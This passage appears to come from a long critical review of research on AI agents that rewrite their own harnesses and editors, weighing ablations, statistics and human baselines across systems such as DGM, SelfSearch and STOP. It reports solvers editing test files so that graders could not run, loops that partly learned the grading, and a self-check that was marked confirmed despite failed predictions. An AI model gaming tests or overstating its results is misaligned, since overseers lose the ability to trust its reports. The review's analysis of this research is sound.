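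In a separate experiment, the developers let DGM-H also rewrite the parent-picking rule, starting from random choice. This version averaged 0.491 over both tasks, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the human-designed rule. None of these differences is significant, and there is no sign that the system can yet improve on the human-designed rule.

### Whether an evolved editor writes better edits

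As with the DGM, a frozen-editor run can't answer this question, because the two editors work on different solvers. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* illustrates the problem with two solvers, A and B. Suppose any editor would gain 0.1 from A and 0.8 from B. If an early editor works on A and a later one on B, the later editor will look far better, although the two are equally good. Starting both editors from the same solver with the same budget avoids this problem, but the audit found such a comparison in only four of the 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure.

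Zhang and colleagues ran such a test in a new domain, the grading of solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They held each editor fixed, let it produce 50 new solvers, chose the best one on validation tasks, and measured its gain in test score over the starting solver. They took one evolved editor from each of the runs on paper review and reward design. To separate each editor from the solver that had evolved with it, they removed the code changes that affected one or the other.

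| Starting solver | Editor | Median gain | Smallest gain in five runs | Largest gain in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Initial | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Evolved | Initial | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| Initial | Evolved | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Evolved | Evolved | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

This is much stronger evidence for the compounding claim than a frozen-editor run. Starting from the same solver, the evolved editors did far better on a task that had not been used to develop them, and the evolved solvers contributed little. Editors from the customised DGM had a median gain of zero.

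Although the domain was new, the starting solver had the same defect as before. It scored zero on mathematics grading, as it had on paper review, because its answers were in the wrong format. The evolved editors came from runs that had already overcome this problem, so some of their advantage may be knowledge of this one fault. A starting solver that already gives valid grades would make a better test. The developers did give an evolved editor a working, human-built grader, and over 200 iterations the test score rose from 0.670 to 0.700. But they did not try the initial editor on the same grader, so this result can't show which editor is better.

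The advantage also shrank when both editors could change. After 200 iterations of the full system on mathematics grading, runs that started from evolved agents reached 0.640 (0.550–0.720) and runs that started from the initial agent reached 0.610 (0.510–0.680), which is not a significant difference. Evolved editors had already gained 0.630 in 50 iterations while frozen, so the longer runs added almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues point out that gains become harder at higher scores. The evolved editors provided a head start, but there is no sign that later gains came faster.

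*Improve How You Improve* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) also compares improvers from common starting points, but with programs that already worked. In its robot-navigation system, RPSI-Nav, both the navigation program and the rules for revising it changed as the robot searched for objects in simulated homes. The researchers saved the revision rules after 0, 50 and 100 episodes and applied each version to the same two navigation programs. The three versions raised the initial program's success rate by 2.2, 3.1 and 4.7 points, and that of an already improved program by 0.7, 1.7 and 2.6 points. The same small language model, with 7 billion parameters, did the diagnosis, coding and checking throughout, so no stronger model took over the editing.

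Li and colleagues also started from the evolved rules and compared freezing them with letting them keep changing. Over five paired runs, further changes added 1.8 points, with a spread of 0.45. Each run had 100 episodes, so these figures fit a gain of two episodes in four runs and one in the fifth. The effect is consistent but tiny, and because every run used the same episodes, the spread doesn't show how much the result would vary with others.

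### An editable editor that stayed the same

A system that is allowed to edit its own editor may not do so. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang et al., 2026) ran Hyperagents on six text-based and visual games and used a language model to classify the changes that survived to the end. None of the 345 surviving changes affected the editor. The system still improved on new instances of five of the six games, and its score on a combat game rose from 0.597 to 1.433. These gains must have come from editing the solver, so they are not evidence of compounding, even though the system allows it.

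The same team then started from an existing DeepSeek harness and built a variant that explicitly invites changes to the editor. This time, about 40% of the surviving changes affected the editor. On the combat game, the existing harness scored 0.751, the variant with a frozen editor 1.207, and the full variant 1.326. Xu and colleagues report a single score for each, without an interval, so the difference between the frozen and full variants could be chance.

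### SelfSearch: improvement without benchmark scores

*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) removed benchmark tasks and scores from the search. The agent reads records of earlier editing sessions, which contain the reasoning, tool calls, errors and code changes, and then edits a copy of its own code. The edited copy becomes the editor for the next session. Two lines of agents develop side by side for ten generations. Agents in the "capability" line are prompted to add new tools, and those in the "adaptive" line are prompted to find better ways to change their approach when a plan fails. Agents in each line read the latest records from both lines.

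In this design, selection of lucky scores can't inflate the result, as it can in the DGM and Hyperagents. The search never selects agents for high scores, and the developers evaluate the last agent in each line whatever its quality. People still shaped the search by refining the prompts over pilot runs, based on the agents' transcripts and code changes but not on benchmark results.

The initial agent comes from the DGM's code. Its successors saw no benchmark failures, yet they soon wrote themselves the same kind of file-viewing and text-replacement tools as the DGM's agents had. This supports the suspicion that such edits did not require failure logs, since any long editing session exposes the inconvenience of working without these tools.

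Some of the new tools helped only with editing. The GPT agents built a reader for the records of past sessions and refined it over several generations, but did not use it on any of 269 benchmark tasks. To find out whether such improvements to the editor mattered, the developers ran two ablations. In one, the initial agent made every edit. In the other, improved agents made the edits but could not read the records, which tests the claim about experience. The table gives the share of 120 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the final agents solved.

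| Models and line | Initial agent | Frozen editor | No records | Full SelfSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, capability | 75.0 | 73.3 | 75.0 | 77.5 |
| GPT, adaptive | 75.0 | 75.8 | 73.3 | 75.0 |
| GPT, mean | 75.0 | 74.6 | 74.2 | 76.2 |
| DeepSeek, capability | 81.7 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 86.7 |
| DeepSeek, adaptive | 81.7 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 86.7 |
| DeepSeek, mean | 81.7 | 83.8 | 83.8 | 86.7 |

With the GPT models, the two final agents from the full search solved 183 tasks in total, and the two from the frozen-editor search solved 179, a difference of two tasks per agent. With the DeepSeek models, the totals were 208 and 201, a difference of 3.5 tasks per agent.

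A single score of 75% on 120 tasks has a standard error of about 4 points, or nearly five tasks. The comparison between agents is somewhat more precise because they all attempt the same tasks, and only tasks on which two agents disagree contribute to the difference. In Yang and colleagues' results with DeepSeek, the initial agent solved 98 tasks and each final agent solved 104, including 95 that the initial agent also solved. Each final agent therefore solved nine tasks that the initial agent missed and missed three that the initial agent solved, so the two disagreed on 12 tasks. The final GPT agents disagreed with their initial agent on 11 and 12 tasks.

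If chance alone decides each disagreement, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the number of disagreements, or about 3.5 tasks for a pair of agents. Averaging over two lines reduces it to about 2.4 tasks, assuming that the lines vary independently and that the full and frozen-editor agents disagree about as often as the final and initial ones. The observed differences of 2 and 3.5 tasks are then 0.8 and 1.4 standard errors, and only about 1.6 when combined. The no-record differences, 2.5 and 3.5 tasks, are no clearer.

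This calculation leaves out variation between searches, and the developers ran each search only once per model family. The direction of the effect also differs between the GPT lines, since the frozen editor did better by one task in the adaptive line. SWE-bench Verified was poorly suited to detecting a difference with GPT, because the full search gained only 1.5 tasks on it. The same agents gained about 6 points on average on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so an ablation there would have examined a larger effect.

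Ablations that freeze the editor's code also can't show how much of the gain depends on having a stronger model write the edits. Every version used the stronger model as the editor, with GPT-5.6 Sol writing edits for agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and DeepSeek V4 Pro writing them for agents that ran on V4 Flash. V4 Pro's harnesses scored higher than Sol's with both solvers, but only by two to four tasks, and the two editors worked from different prompts. Separating the editor's contribution from the solver's requires experiments that swap models between the roles.

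### Whether the frozen-editor effect replicates

The table lists the frozen-editor comparisons. The last column shows how much of the full system's gain over the starting point remained when the initial editor made every edit.

| System and task | Start | Frozen editor | Full system | Gain that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM, SWE-bench Verified | 20.0 | 39.0 | 50.0 | 63% |
| DGM, Polyglot | 14.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 58% |
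| DGM-H, paper review | 0.0 | 0.0 | 71.0 | 0% |
| DGM-H, reward design | 0.060 | 0.213 | 0.372 | 49% |
| SelfSearch, GPT | 75.0 | 74.6 | 76.2 | None |
| SelfSearch, DeepSeek | 81.7 | 83.8 | 86.7 | 42% |
| RPSI-Nav, object search | 54.2 | 57.7 | 63.1 | 39% |
| Hyperagents variant, combat game | 0.751 | 1.207 | 1.326 | 79% |

The full system had the higher average in all eight comparisons, which would be unlikely if letting the editor improve made no difference. But this is weaker evidence than eight independent experiments would give, because several comparisons share a system and several rest on a single run. The teams that ran the comparisons had also built the systems or variants they were testing.

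The size of the effect does not replicate. On paper review, the frozen editor rarely overcame the formatting problem, and SelfSearch with GPT showed almost no gain even without freezing. In the other six rows, between 39% and 79% of the gain remained when the editor was frozen. Improving the editor therefore seems to help in most of these systems, accounting for about a fifth to three-fifths of the gain in those six rows.

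Part of this variation probably comes from the quality of the first editor. The DGM's frozen editor still had o1 and carefully written prompts to guide what it built, while DGM-H's had a one-sentence instruction. Freezing a weak first editor makes the effect look larger because later editors have more room to improve on it. A stricter control would freeze the best editor that people can write. The hand-customised DGM comes closest to this, and DGM-H did not significantly outperform it.

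## Seven models as editor and solver: crossing the two roles

Some of the gain in SelfSearch and the DGM may come from the helper models that wrote or planned the edits. To test how much the editor matters, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, swapped seven models between the roles of editor and solver on three benchmarks. The best and worst editors were at most 3.1 points apart on average, and models that edited their own harness gained about as much as with other editors. This is evidence against attributing the gain to a stronger editor, at least when the edits are mostly written instructions, since editors that rewrite code differ much more from one another.

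### How the grid works

The models range from Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model with 9 billion parameters, to Claude Opus 4.6. The benchmarks are SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks), MCP-Atlas (500 tasks that each need several calls to outside services such as databases) and SkillsBench (86 tasks in 11 fields, from data analysis to audio).

The solver works through a benchmark in batches. After each batch, the editor reads the transcripts, scores and grader feedback, then edits the harness for the next batch. The edits are mostly skills, which are instruction files the solver can load when a task needs them. On MCP-Atlas, the editor may also rewrite the system prompt and add notes to a memory. It can't change the tools on any benchmark. On each benchmark, all pairings share the same starting harness, prompts and budget.

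The solver's score on a task is final before the editor sees the attempt, so an edit can't raise the score on the task that prompted it. The overall score includes the first batch, which the solver attempts with the unedited harness. The editor's instructions never change, so the grid tests how the choice of editor model affects the score, but not whether gains compound.

Lin and colleagues start from a pairwise gain. For editor e and solver s,

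gain(e, s) = pass rate of s with e's edits − pass rate of s with the starting harness.

They then summarise each role differently. An editor's score is its average gain across three solvers, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B. A solver's score is its maximum gain with those same three models as editors. The experiment therefore covers 30 of the 42 possible pairings of seven editors with six solvers.

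### How much the editor mattered

The table gives each editor's average gain in percentage points.

| Editor | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.4 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.8 | 1.0 | 3.8 |

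The smallest editor came within 0.6 points of Opus on SWE-bench and ranked first on SkillsBench. In one SkillsBench task, Opus as solver did not filter a stream of events and scored 0.67. It scored 1.0 with a skill from either Opus or Qwen3.5-9B, and both skills listed the same five steps.

The differences between editors on SWE-bench are about as large as chance would produce. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran the same agents repeatedly on this benchmark and found standard deviations above 1.5 points between runs. If each score has an error of 1.5 points, an editor's average over three solvers has an error of about 0.9 points. Seven equally good editors would typically span about 2.3 points, which matches the observed range.

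But a real difference of a point or two could also go unnoticed. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis in which detecting a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. Lin and colleagues report one score per pairing, without an interval.

"Flat" also understates the differences between editors on the other two benchmarks. The 3-point range there is larger than the average gain, which is only about 2 points. On MCP-Atlas, Opus's edits produced six times the gain of Qwen3-235B's. Among the six models that also served as solvers, the editors' gains on MCP-Atlas follow the order of their own scores, except for Qwen3-32B. This may be a small effect of model strength, and MCP-Atlas is also where editors could change the most.

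### When a model edits its own harness

Only Opus, Sonnet and Qwen3-235B serve as both editor and solver. The next table compares each solver's gain from its own edits with its gain from the strongest editor, its gain from the smallest editor and its average gain from the six other editors.

| Solver and benchmark | Start | Own edits | Opus edits | Qwen3.5-9B edits | Six other editors, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
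| Opus, SWE-bench | 74.2 | +2.2 | (own) | +2.2 | +2.3 |
| Opus, MCP-Atlas | 61.0 | +3.4 | (own) | +1.6 | +2.3 |
| Opus, SkillsBench | 25.6 | +4.6 | (own) | +1.1 | +4.4 |
| Sonnet, SWE-bench | 73.2 | +2.4 | +2.8 | 0.0 | +2.0 |
| Sonnet, MCP-Atlas | 54.0 | +3.0 | +3.2 | +1.6 | +2.6 |
| Sonnet, SkillsBench | 24.4 | +1.2 | +3.5 | +7.0 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, SWE-bench | 20.7 | +19.3 | +17.3 | +18.1 | +17.4 |
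| Qwen3-235B, MCP-Atlas | 25.0 | −0.7 | +4.3 | −0.1 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, SkillsBench | 4.7 | +1.1 | −1.2 | +3.4 | +0.5 |

Solvers gained from their own edits in eight of the nine cases. The average gain was 4.1 points with their own edits and 3.7 with the other editors' edits. For Sonnet and Qwen3-235B, Opus's edits added an average of 0.6 points more than their own, though the individual differences ranged from −2.3 to +5.0.

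Qwen3-235B on MCP-Atlas showed the largest difference and is the main exception to the flat pattern. It lost 0.7 points with its own edits and gained 4.3 with Opus's. A developer who had tested it only with Opus's edits would have reported a clear improvement that depended entirely on the stronger model.

The three Opus rows are the cleanest same-model control, because the experiment contains no stronger model that could have supplied the gain. The gains are small, at 11 and 17 extra tasks out of 500 on two benchmarks and 4 out of 86 on the third. All seven editors raised Opus's score on all three benchmarks, but these 21 comparisons share only three baseline scores. If one baseline score was low by chance, every editor would look helpful on that benchmark.

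SkillsBench is especially noisy. Lin and colleagues say they averaged five trials per task, but every score they list matches a whole number of tasks out of 86, as a single trial would give. One task is worth 1.2 points, and the best and worst editors differ by 8 tasks out of 258.

### Which solvers gained

The solvers differed much more. The table shows the published maximum gain for each solver, with the average over the same three editors in brackets.

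| Solver | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 4.4 (4.3) | 1.0 (0.2) | 5.8 (4.3) |
| Qwen3-235B | 19.3 (17.9) | 4.3 (1.6) | 1.1 (−0.4) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.8 (12.7) | 7.0 (4.0) | 7.0 (6.2) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.4 (0.3) | 3.6 (0.9) | 15.1 (12.4) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8 (2.7) | 3.2 (2.7) | 3.5 (0.8) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.6 (2.4) | 3.6 (2.5) | 5.8 (4.6) |

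The maximum is a poor summary because it keeps the luckiest of three scores. With an error of 1.5 points per score, the best of three equally good editors will on average look 1.3 points better than it is. Haiku's three gains on SWE-bench, for example, were −1.0, +2.4 and −0.6, so the published figure is 2.4 although the average is close to zero.

Lin and colleagues conclude that mid-tier solvers gain most, and on SWE-bench this still holds when averages are used. Strong solvers had less room to improve because they already solved nearly three-quarters of the tasks. On MCP-Atlas the peak is much lower, and on SkillsBench the pattern is irregular.

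The SkillsBench transcripts point to two problems with weak solvers. First, they often don't load the skills. Qwen3-32B loaded one in 25% of its runs, compared with 96% for Opus. In one case, Qwen3-32B named the right skill but put the request inside a longer command, which the harness rejected. Second, weak solvers don't follow the skills they load. A language model judged that Opus followed the loaded instructions in 76% of cases and Qwen3-32B in 14%. One skill for making an audiobook listed several speech programs to try in turn, but Qwen3-32B never tried the others after its first attempt failed.

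But these two rates don't fully explain the gains. GPT-OSS-120B loaded a skill in fewer than half of its runs and gained 7 points on SkillsBench, while Qwen3-235B loaded one in almost every run and gained about 1 point.

The mid-tier pattern may not hold for other loops either. In *Evo-Harness* (2026), a system that also turns experience into skills, three Claude Opus models gained 3.7 to 4.5 points, while two open models, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS, gained about 1 point.

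### Why flat editors don't prove that the edits worked

If seven very different models produce similar gains, they may all have found the same useful lessons. The Opus and Qwen3.5-9B skills with the same five steps fit this explanation. But the lessons may also have hardly mattered, and any plausible skill file might have had the same effect, perhaps by prompting the solver to plan or check its work.

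This worry applies to the SWE-bench results for Qwen3-235B, where every editor raised the score by 14 to 19 points, from 20.7% to between 35% and 40%. Gains this large and uniform suggest that the same obstacle disappeared each time. The cause could be good advice that every editor gave, or simply the presence of a skill. The grid can't distinguish these explanations because it has no placebo editor that writes empty, random or irrelevant skills. Other experiments do include such editors.

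Some indirect evidence suggests that a skill file's content matters, not just its presence. *SkillsBench* (2026) had three agents write their own skills before attempting the tasks. The agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower with these skills than with none, whereas skills curated by people raised their scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points. The result also fits the claim that experience matters, since the agents wrote their skills without seeing any failures. But they ran on newer models in different harnesses, and the result is not evidence about SWE-bench, where the largest gain in the grid occurred.

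### Editors that rewrite code

The strongest evidence that editors are not always interchangeable comes from *Evo-Bench*, by Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026). They gave nine editors the same solver, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and let them rewrite the harness code. On 448 held-out tasks, the gains ranged from 6.2 points with Gemma-4-31B as the editor to 16.6 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Most of the difference came from search tasks. The starting harness had little more than a shell, so the editors had to build tools for searching and reading the web. Search gains ranged from 12.5 to 34.8 points. On office tasks, where new tools helped less, no editor gained more than 3.3 points.

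Huang and colleagues ran each search once, but a 10-point gap on 448 tasks is too large to dismiss as scoring noise. Some features of the design may have widened the gap, though. They kept only tasks whose scores rose and fell with the overall quality of the harness, which makes differences between editors easier to see. They chose those tasks using harnesses written by four models, and three of those models then took the top three places. The editors had equal budgets of iterations, steps and hours, but GPT-5.6 Sol's editing cost over $500 and DeepSeek V4 Pro's cost less than $1.

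They also crossed two editors with three solvers, with one pairing using the same model in both roles. GLM-5.2 rose from 38.0 to 48.4 with its own edits, but only to 42.7 with Qwen3.7-Max's. The whole advantage of self-editing came from 64 general tasks, where Qwen3.7-Max's harness cut GLM-5.2's score from 73.4 to 46.9. Qwen3.7-Max's edits helped GLM-5.2 slightly more than its own edits did on search and equally on office work, so the domain scores don't support the idea that a model is generally its own best editor.

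Same-model loops can also fail badly when they edit code. Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, started four models from a 49-line harness and let each rewrite the program it was running on. The loop accepted any new version that ran, without checking whether it scored higher. After five rounds, the changes on held-out tasks were:

| Model in both roles | Change | 95% interval |
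|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | +5.26 | +1.4 to +9.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (mean of three runs) | +4.95 | +1.5 to +8.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | +1.93 | −2.0 to +6.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −9.23 | −13.8 to −4.8 |

The first two rows are good evidence that a model can improve its own harness without a stronger editor or selection on scores. Luna, the weaker GPT model, damaged its harness by adding code that deleted old parts of the conversation when the history grew long. This removed information that the solver needed, so runs became longer. Luna wrongly treated the longer runs as pointless repetition and cut the history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000.

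In a same-model loop, a poor result could mean that the model edits badly or that it can't make use of a good harness. Xu separates the two explanations for Luna by comparing the starting harness with Codex, which OpenAI's engineers built. Luna scored 8.3 points higher in Codex, so it could use a good harness even though it could not write one.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

The flat result contrasts with an older one from *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023), in which self-editing helped only the strongest model. STOP starts with a short program called an improver, which takes a solution to a task, prompts a language model for better versions, scores them and returns the best. Because the improver is a program, it can also take its own code as input and improve it.

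To score an improver I, the system applies it to n tasks and averages the results:

û(I) = (1/n) × the sum of u(I(u, s, L)) over the tasks,

where u is a task's scoring function, s its initial solution and L the language model. Each round then produces the next improver from the last, I(t) = I(t−1)(û, I(t−1), L). In words, the current improver rewrites itself to raise the average score of the solutions it produces.

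The main task was to work out which bits of a 10-bit string determine its label when some of the example labels are wrong. With GPT-4, the average score on new instances rose over the first three rounds. One improved version also beat the original on five other tasks when both started from the same initial solutions. It scored 75% to the original's 21% on one logic puzzle, but only 22.1% to 20.6% on an assignment problem. With GPT-3.5, only 3 of 25 runs produced a gain of at least 3%, and the average score fell. The average also fell with Mixtral, but more slowly.

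GPT-3.5's original improver scored 65%, against 61% for GPT-4's, so GPT-3.5 did not start from a worse position. Its ideas were often reasonable, but its code was too simple or wrong. It sometimes proposed replacing random strings in a program, which did little harm to a short solution but broke the longer improver.

Several differences could explain why model strength mattered here but made little difference in the grid. A solver can ignore a bad skill, but a bug in an improver spoils everything the improver does next, including its own revision. Zelikman and colleagues also showed the model only the improver's code and a general description of the goal, not the downstream task or any failed attempts, whereas the editors in the grid could read what had gone wrong. Finally, the same model wrote the improver, ran inside it and produced the solutions, so changing the model affected every role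 at once.

GPT-3.5 and Mixtral may also have fallen below a minimum level of ability that even small models from 2026 exceed. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a survey, interprets the grid this way and places the threshold for editing skills and prompts at around 32 billion parameters. That seems too high, given how well the 9-billion-parameter editor did on two of the three benchmarks. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* still considers a stronger editor essential for small models and for loops that must write complex control code from raw transcripts. Luna's failure supports the claim about code, and it means that the grid's flat result can't rule out a helper's contribution in systems such as the DGM and SelfSearch, whose editors rewrite code.

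## One recipe across eight languages: same-model loops, a human harness and a planted fact

A model can sometimes improve its own harness without a stronger model to write the edits, as GLM-5.3 did. In *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a same-model loop for each of three models in eight programming languages, 24 settings in all, and compared each evolved harness with one built by people. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved a lot in every language except Python, while GPT-5-mini gained almost nothing. Much of the improvement seems to come from the rule against editing test files, which engineers already knew. When the researchers planted a fact that no general rule could supply, the loop did not learn it, although the test was weak.

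### How the loop works

The tasks come from *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), a collection of real software issues. The solver changes a project's code, and the grader then adds hidden tests and runs them. For each language, the loop learns from 20 tasks, and the final score comes from held-out tasks. The starting harness, or seed, has only a shell, a two-sentence system prompt and instructions for submitting an answer, with no advice about testing or building the code.

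The loop runs for three rounds. After the solver tries the 20 tasks, a fixed program sorts the failures into classes such as "ran out of budget" or "never built the project". The model then reads each failed run and the grader's record of which tests ran, and writes a diagnosis. Next, acting as editor, the model can change the prompt, the tools, a memory of at most 12 short lessons, and hooks, which are small programs that can add a reminder during a run. It must also predict which tasks the edit will fix and which it might break.

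The next round tests the edit on the same 20 tasks and gives the new harness the selection score

s − 2ρ,

where s is the share of tasks it solves and ρ is the share that the best harness so far solved but the new one does not. The factor of 2 makes it hard for an edit to win by fixing some tasks and breaking others. If no version does at least as well as the seed, the loop returns the seed.

Haiku's C++ run was the most successful. The seed solved 10% of the learning tasks. In 16 of the 18 failures, the solver had added its own test cases to existing test files. These changes conflicted with the grader's tests, so no tests ran and the task scored zero even if the fix was correct. Haiku added a rule against editing test files, and the score rose to 62.5%. In the second round, it added a hook that reminds the solver to build the project and run the failing test before submitting, and the score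 rose to 72.5%. The third round brought no improvement. On held-out tasks, the final harness scored 87.1%, compared with 12.9% for the seed.

The prediction was less impressive. The next round's evaluation listed one predicted fix that had happened and four that had not, but it still marked the prediction as confirmed because the overall score had risen. That is a loose standard for what Yang and colleagues call a falsifiable contract.

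### Large gains for Haiku, none for GPT-5-mini or Python

The human-built comparison was mini-SWE-agent, a small general-purpose coding harness. All three harnesses had limits of 80 steps and $1.50 per attempt, which exclude the cost of the search. The table gives the percentage of held-out attempts that succeeded in selected settings, and each model's average over all eight languages.

| Model and language | Seed | mini-SWE-agent | Evolved harness |
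|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, C++ | 12.9 | 61.9 | 87.1 |
| Haiku 4.5, Java | 2.9 | 51.4 | 82.9 |
| Haiku 4.5, Python | 75.0 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| **Haiku 4.5, average** | 26.4 | 56.5 | 74.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Java | 24.3 | 35.7 | 54.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Rust | 18.5 | 44.4 | 35.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Python | 73.2 | 71.4 | 66.1 |
| **DeepSeek-V4-Flash, average** | 36.3 | 52.0 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5-mini, C | 28.3 | 46.7 | 36.7 |
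| GPT-5-mini, Python | 67.9 | 65.5 | 67.9 |
| **GPT-5-mini, average** | 33.5 | 36.1 | 34.8 |

Yang and colleagues say that the evolved harness matched or beat the human harness, mini-SWE-agent, in 14 of the 24 settings, but their full list of scores gives 16 (15 wins and a tie). Half of these are with Haiku, where the evolved harness leads by an average of 18 points, which is too large to be chance. With DeepSeek it leads by only 3 points, about the size of the statistical error in that average, and GPT-5-mini did slightly better with the human harness.

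The samples are also smaller than the description suggests. The paper's accounts list 2,820 held-out attempts for the seed and evolved harnesses together, or about 59 per harness in each setting, whereas fifty held-out tasks with three attempts each would give 150. The percentages fit the lower number. For example, the Go scores all correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 54. The loop ran only once per setting.

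The Python result may come mostly from easier tasks rather than from the language. *Multi-SWE-bench* covers seven other languages and adds the 500 Python tasks of SWE-bench Verified for comparison. Annotators of the two benchmarks estimated that 9% of the Python tasks would take a person an hour or more, against 20% to 68% in the other languages. The seed already succeeded in about 70% of its Python attempts, so a harness may have had less to fix.

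GPT-5-mini may have made few mistakes that a harness could prevent, as Yang and colleagues believe, or it may have been poor at editing its own harness. The human harness also helped it little on average, which supports the first explanation. But in C the human harness added 18 points and the loop only 8, so the loop probably missed something useful there. Giving GPT-5-mini a harness that Haiku evolved would help distinguish the two explanations.

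### Is mini-SWE-agent a fair expert equivalent?

mini-SWE-agent was built for general use. The documentation for *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0* describes a simple, fast default and recommends it to users who "don't want to overfit to a specific agent scaffold". The loop, by contrast, had 20 tasks in each language, the grader's records and three rounds to specialise. Beating a general harness under these conditions shows that specialisation helps, but a human engineer could have specialised the harness too.

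*Multi-SWE-bench* did some of this work when it adapted three Python harnesses, including OpenHands, to the other languages. Its engineers rewrote the prompts, fixed commands that crashed or never finished, and kept compiled files out of submissions, since these could stop a code change from applying. They also found that OpenHands was turning tabs into spaces in the submitted changes, which made some of them unusable, especially in Go. The loop repairs much the same kinds of fault. The published scores for these harnesses come from older models, so they can't be compared with Haiku's. A fair comparison would give an engineer the same 20 tasks and grader records for each language, with a fixed number of hours.

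The human harness may already have contained the loop's main discovery. According to *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), mini-SWE-agent's usual prompt for SWE-bench forbids changes to tests, and *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) reproduces a version with the same instruction. Yang and colleagues ran mini-SWE-agent unmodified but do not say whether they used this prompt. If they did, Haiku's 18-point advantage must come from something else, such as more emphatic wording or the build instructions. If they didn't, the human baseline lacked an instruction that mini-SWE-agent's developers provide for this kind of task. In either case, a large part of the gain over the seed came from adding a rule that people had already written.

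The rule also partly reflects the benchmark. Many projects want contributors to add tests. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, which measures whether agents follow a project's policies, replaced the standard instruction with one to add or update tests when behaviour changes. Yang and colleagues accept that their absolute gains partly reflect what the loop learned about the grading.

A further experiment shows how much of the gain came from general advice. The researchers had DeepSeek condense the lessons from all the languages into ten guidelines that name no particular commands or files. They then measured how much of the gain these guidelines preserved:

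retention = (score with the guidelines − seed score) / (score with the language's own harness − seed score).

Retention was 1.08 in Go, 1.13 in JavaScript, 0.68 in Java, 0.65 in C++ and 0.48 in TypeScript. These ratios convert to an average score of about 50% for the guidelines over the five languages, compared with 47% for mini-SWE-agent and 55% for the harnesses evolved for each language. So for DeepSeek, a short list of sound engineering habits did about as well as the human harness, and specialising by language added around 5 points.

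The harnesses also helped in 18 of 20 combinations when the researchers moved them unchanged to another language. The worst exception was the JavaScript harness in TypeScript, which had a retention of −2.30, meaning that the score fell from 44% to about zero. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the missing instruction to check that the code compiles, since TypeScript tests can pass even when the compiler would reject the code. But the seed also lacks this instruction and scored 44%, so something in the JavaScript harness must have lowered the score.

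### What the edits repaired

To find the source of the gains, Yang and colleagues looked at the 256 held-out tasks that the evolved harnesses solved more often than the seed did. In 88% of them, the seed's attempts showed a self-inflicted error, with the solver editing a test file in 81% and making changes that stopped the tests from building in another 7%. The researchers conclude that the harness helps a model use abilities it already has. They found no case where it enabled a repair the model could not otherwise have produced.

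The 88% is hard to interpret without knowing how common the same errors were among tasks that did not improve. If the seed edited test files in most of its failures, most recovered tasks would show that error regardless of what caused the recovery. The detector also counts any change to a test file, including changes that might not conflict with the grader's tests.

Other evidence supports this explanation. In Haiku's C++ run, the grader's records show that no tests ran in 16 of the 18 failures. Across the 24 settings, the seed's error rate correlates strongly with the later gain (r = 0.81). The correlation is 0.85 within Haiku's eight languages and 0.54 within DeepSeek's, but only 0.12 within GPT-5-mini's.

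GPT-5-mini's 33 recovered tasks, out of 256 in total, seem mostly due to luck. Its average score rose by only about one point, so it must have lost nearly as much on other tasks. Just under half of the 33 showed one of the two errors.

The claim that each language has its own typical error is weaker. Yang and colleagues attribute 70% of the detected C++ errors to code that does not compile, but their detector also fires when a conflict over test files stops the tests from building, as happened in Haiku's C++ run.

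The loop almost never wrote new tools. To see whether one would help, the researchers gave Haiku a ready-made tool for finding duplicated code, on a set of tasks chosen to make it useful. The loop raised the score from 11.1% to 22.2% without the tool, but the score ended at 9.3% with it. This was a single comparison, but it suggests that even a plausible addition from human designers can hurt performance.

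### Swapping the editor in one setting

All of these loops used one model in both roles, so they don't show whether a better editor would have achieved more. Yang and colleagues tested this in a single setting, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash solving Go tasks. The score rose from 18.5% for the seed to 33.3% with DeepSeek as its own editor, 34.2% with the small open model GPT-OSS-20B, and 35.6% with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. They take this as evidence that the gain does not depend on a strong editor.

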